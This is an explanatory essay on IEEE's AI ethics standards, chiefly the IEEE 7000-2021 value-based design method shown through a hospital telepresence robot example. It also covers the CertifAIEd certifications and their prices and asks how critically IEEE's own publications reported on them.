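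**Values.** The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism:** what would widespread use of the system help or harm? Specialists could reach patients sooner, but frightened people might have nobody at the bedside.
- **Virtue ethics:** how would it affect people's character in the long run? Doctors who regularly give bad news through a screen might become less compassionate.
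- **Duty ethics:** which of their own principles do team members want society to keep? One might believe that nobody should learn from a machine that they are dying.

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it. The team groups the answers under a few "core values", such as compassion, and notes the concrete qualities that would put each one into practice for a patient. Because the answers are rarely complete, the team adds missing values from law and philosophy. In a hospital, these would probably include medical confidentiality, which a worried family might not mention.

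Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values against seven criteria. These include whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. The ranking sets the priorities for development, so developers will sacrifice the lowest-ranked values when money or time runs out, even though Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method doesn't treat values as trade-offs.

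**Requirements, risks and the record.** Next, the team turns each quality into an "ethical value requirement", worded precisely enough to test. It works out what could stop the system from meeting the requirement, which the standard calls a threat, and designs a control against it. For especially risky systems, which would probably include this one, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains. All of this goes into a "Value Register" as a numbered chain, so that anyone can later trace a feature back to the value behind it. Part of the hospital's register could look like this:

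| Core value | Quality | Requirement | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Human presence | A clinician at the bedside gives any terminal prognosis | The remote doctor doesn't know who is in the room | The doctor confirms that a colleague is there before the call connects |
| Compassion | Time to prepare | Relatives chosen by the patient know that the robot is coming | The robot arrives unannounced | An alert goes out as the robot nears the room |
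| Dignity | Being able to follow | The patient hears the doctor without a relative's help | The robot can't reach the patient's better ear | The patient gets a headset |

In Compliance Magazine's own remedy is the alert, which would use geofencing, a virtual boundary that sends a message when a device crosses it, so that the family could ask for the robot to give only minor news. This would have helped, but a family in intensive care would still have to guess what the doctor was about to say and object in time. Requiring a clinician at the bedside addresses the daughter's complaint more directly, and it is mostly a matter of staffing. Spiekermann and Winkler make the same point about the fashion shop, saying that a help button in an app is useless unless the shop employs enough people to answer it.

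The record remains useful after launch. If patients were distressed by something nobody had predicted, the team would add it to the register and go through requirements, threats and controls again.

### What the working group wanted

Spiekermann reports that the group decided early on not to make "better AI", algorithmic accountability or ethical algorithms the standard's main focus. Members had answered two surveys about their expectations, and the group thought this focus would considerably reduce the standard's mission. The Quintana case supports that decision, because the robot was essentially a mobile video-call device and a better algorithm would not have changed what happened.

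Many members also emphasised that employers don't give engineers "enough time or autonomy" to work on values. To deal with this, the standard's introduction calls for organisations to provide commitment from top management, an open project culture, a readiness to involve many stakeholders, and enough time and resources. The standard also creates the role of "Value Lead" for someone who knows both ethics and engineering and guides the team through the process without becoming "the person in charge of ethics". Engineers can therefore point to a document that entitles their team to time for this work, but only if their company has adopted the standard.

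The group took five years to produce the standard. Spiekermann, whose 2016 textbook was the starting point, wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. The members later replied to more than a thousand comments over three ballots, and IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. She counts 154 experts who took part at some point, though the working group had 34 members.

Most of the evidence that the method works comes from Spiekermann and her colleagues. In three case studies, each participant identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. This is good evidence that the three questions make people think more widely, but not that the finished products were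 any better, since a team can identify problems without fixing them.

They openly acknowledge the method's difficulties. The telemedicine company had already settled its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Suppliers have to open their systems to inspection, which many won't do. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, but said they would "definitely use it again".

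### The standards become free

At the launch, people could buy IEEE 7000-2021 or look at a read-only version. In November 2022 it also became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, a joint standard of IEEE and the two main international standards bodies. On 17 January 2023, IEEE SA made a group of its ethics standards free to download, which it announced in *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance Standards* (2023). Hong counts seven in *Engineers Launch Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance Standards*, including those on transparency and on digital services for children.

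IEEE 7000-2021 is one of the seven, so IEEE now offers it under the heading of AI ethics, although its working group had wanted something broader. Engineers who don't work on AI could easily conclude that it doesn't apply to them.

IEEE SA's announcement quotes two companies in support. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, saw a "strategic advantage" in the standards for businesses preparing for the European Union's AI Act. Ernst & Young said that it had helped to develop the standards and supported the certification programme. Both firms sell advice or assessments to other companies, so they had commercial reasons to welcome the announcement.

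No article in Spectrum or The Institute about the launch of IEEE 7000-2021 or free access to the standard has been found. Either would have been a natural subject for The Institute. Free access was especially useful news because members could immediately read a detailed method for ethical design, as could any other engineer with an internet connection.

### The course article of 2021

In 2021 IEEE Spectrum's website published, under The Institute's label, an article about a course. The article was by Johanna Perez, a digital marketing specialist at IEEE Educational Activities, which runs IEEE's courses.

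Perez begins with Microsoft, which had made an introductory course on responsible AI compulsory for all employees, according to a World Economic Forum case study. Perez also cites IBM's internal AI ethics board, which Francesca Rossi, the company's global AI ethics leader and the board's co-leader, had described to the Harvard Business Review. Perez then points readers who want to bring ethical AI into their own business to *AI Standards: Roadmap for Ethical and Responsible Digital Environments*, a programme of five online courses from IEEE Educational Activities and IEEE SA.

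The courses cover how organisations can be transparent, why data about children and students needs protection, and how to fit privacy assessments into software development. These subjects closely match projects in the P7000 series. Perez doesn't mention the series or EAD, however, so readers don't learn that IEEE has also written standards on AI ethics.

The article presents Microsoft and IBM as models to follow. It gives no example of IBM's board stopping or changing a product, and its main source on the board is someone who helps run it. Readers can't tell whether either company's arrangements had made its AI fairer.

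Perez presents ethics as something technical professionals can learn and then document. People who take the courses can earn up to five hours of professional development credit and a digital badge. This makes some sense, as few engineers have studied ethics and a Value Lead needs training. But a badge doesn't provide the time and autonomy that members of the IEEE 7000 working group had said were lacking.

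### CertifAIEd

In December 2025 The Institute published *Two New AI Ethics Certifications Available From IEEE*, about one certificate for people and another for products. ADMIN, a magazine for system administrators, covered the same announcement in a short item, *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*.

The word "new" needs some qualification. IEEE SA states in *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* that it designed the programme with input from stakeholders since 2018. It also has instructions for existing holders who want to transfer their credentials to the "updated" professional programme.

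Both certificates use four sets of criteria, which ADMIN gives in some detail:

- **Transparency:** the values built into a system, and openness about the choices its makers and operators have made.
- **Accountability:** the people and organisations that design a system remain responsible for its results, even if it learns and acts with some autonomy.
- **Algorithmic bias:** the prevention of systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
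- **Privacy:** respect for the private life and public identity of individuals and groups, in a way that upholds their dignity.

A product goes through four phases. In the enquiry, the company and an assessor authorised by IEEE agree on what the assessment will cover. Ethics profiling then establishes how serious the system's ethical risks are and which criteria apply. In the third phase, the assessor compares the company's evidence with those criteria. In the fourth, a successful product receives a certificate and a mark. IEEE SA's product page lists no price. According to its brochure, *AI Ethics Certification*, the company and the assessor discuss the budget during the enquiry.

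The professional certificate is for people with at least a year's experience of using AI at work. They take a course, pass an exam and renew after three years. In October 2026 IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Professional Certification* listed these prices:

| | IEEE members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and exam | $499 | $649 |
| Self-study course | $699 | $799 |
| Total | $1,198 | $1,448 |
| Repeat exam | $299 | $299 |

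Candidates can take a virtual course instead of the self-study one, and the training company sets its price. The Institute's article listed the self-study course at $599 and $699, $100 less than the later prices. The public register of certified professionals had fewer than 200 names.

The four criteria are much narrower than EAD's eight principles and leave out human well-being, effectiveness and the operator's competence. A certificate based on these criteria is weak evidence of safety, although *In Compliance Magazine* writes that it helps people see whether a system is deemed "safe" or "trusted".

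In the case of the hospital robot, an assessor using the certification criteria might notice the problem with Quintana's hearing under bias, or raise his dignity under privacy. But none of the criteria directly covers whether a machine should deliver this news at all, which a team following IEEE 7000 would probably have discussed in its first conversations with patients. Spiekermann and Winkler similarly object to working from fixed lists of values, because a list can draw attention away from what matters most in a particular place. Certification does have the advantage that someone from outside the company looks at the evidence, whereas a team can follow IEEE 7000 with nobody checking.

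IEEE SA markets the product certificate in *IEEE CertifAIEd* as "independent validation". Assessors may well be independent of the company whose product they examine, but they are less independent of IEEE, which wrote the criteria, authorises the assessors and owns the mark.

### Promotion and journalism

IEEE has a financial interest in both articles because it charges for the courses and certificates. The Institute still had reason to cover them, since its job is to tell members what IEEE is doing, and members who want training in AI ethics benefit from knowing that it exists. Perez's job title also appears, but only at the end, after the link to the prices.

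Disclosure helps readers judge Perez's claims, but she still doesn't compare the programme with courses from universities or other professional bodies, and the only person she quotes about it is its author, Eleanor "Nell" Watson. Her article adequately announces the course but gives little evidence that it is worth taking. The Institute's founding charter committed it to balanced reporting of IEEE's news, and the article falls short of that standard.

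Spectrum's own journalists have approached corporate AI ethics very differently. The links below Perez's article include IEEE Spectrum's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement*, an interview from spring 2022. By Spectrum's account, Google fired Gebru, already a well-known AI ethics researcher, in December 2020, apparently over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google later fired the other leader of its AI ethics team. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does research outside the big technology companies, and Alex Hanna left Google to join her.

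The interviewer raises with Gebru the common objection that improving the data sets used to train AI is too hard. Gebru replies by asking whether we would have cars if it were too hard to build a safe one. She thinks developers should accept the extra time and money that careful work on data takes before a product comes out. Hanna goes further and suggests that AI may not be the answer for some communities. Perez's article excludes that conclusion because it starts with companies that have already decided to use AI.

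Gebru's dismissal also counts against the idea that ethics is mainly a skill to acquire. She had far more expertise than any short course could provide, and Google had an ethics team, much as IBM had an ethics board. But she lacked the power to keep her job after criticising a technology that mattered to her employer.

The comparison is limited because an interview with two critics is also one-sided, and Google is not Spectrum's publisher. No reporter is known to have taken the same approach to CertifAIEd, for example by asking how many products had failed an assessment or finding a company that had decided the mark wasn't worth the money.

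The Global Initiative turned ten in April 2026. IEEE SA celebrated the anniversary on its website, but no article about it was found in Spectrum or The Institute. The programme is now called *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* and also covers large language models and generative AI. In 2026, IEEE SA also offered training in buying AI responsibly and a September workshop in Melbourne on its standards and CertifAIEd.
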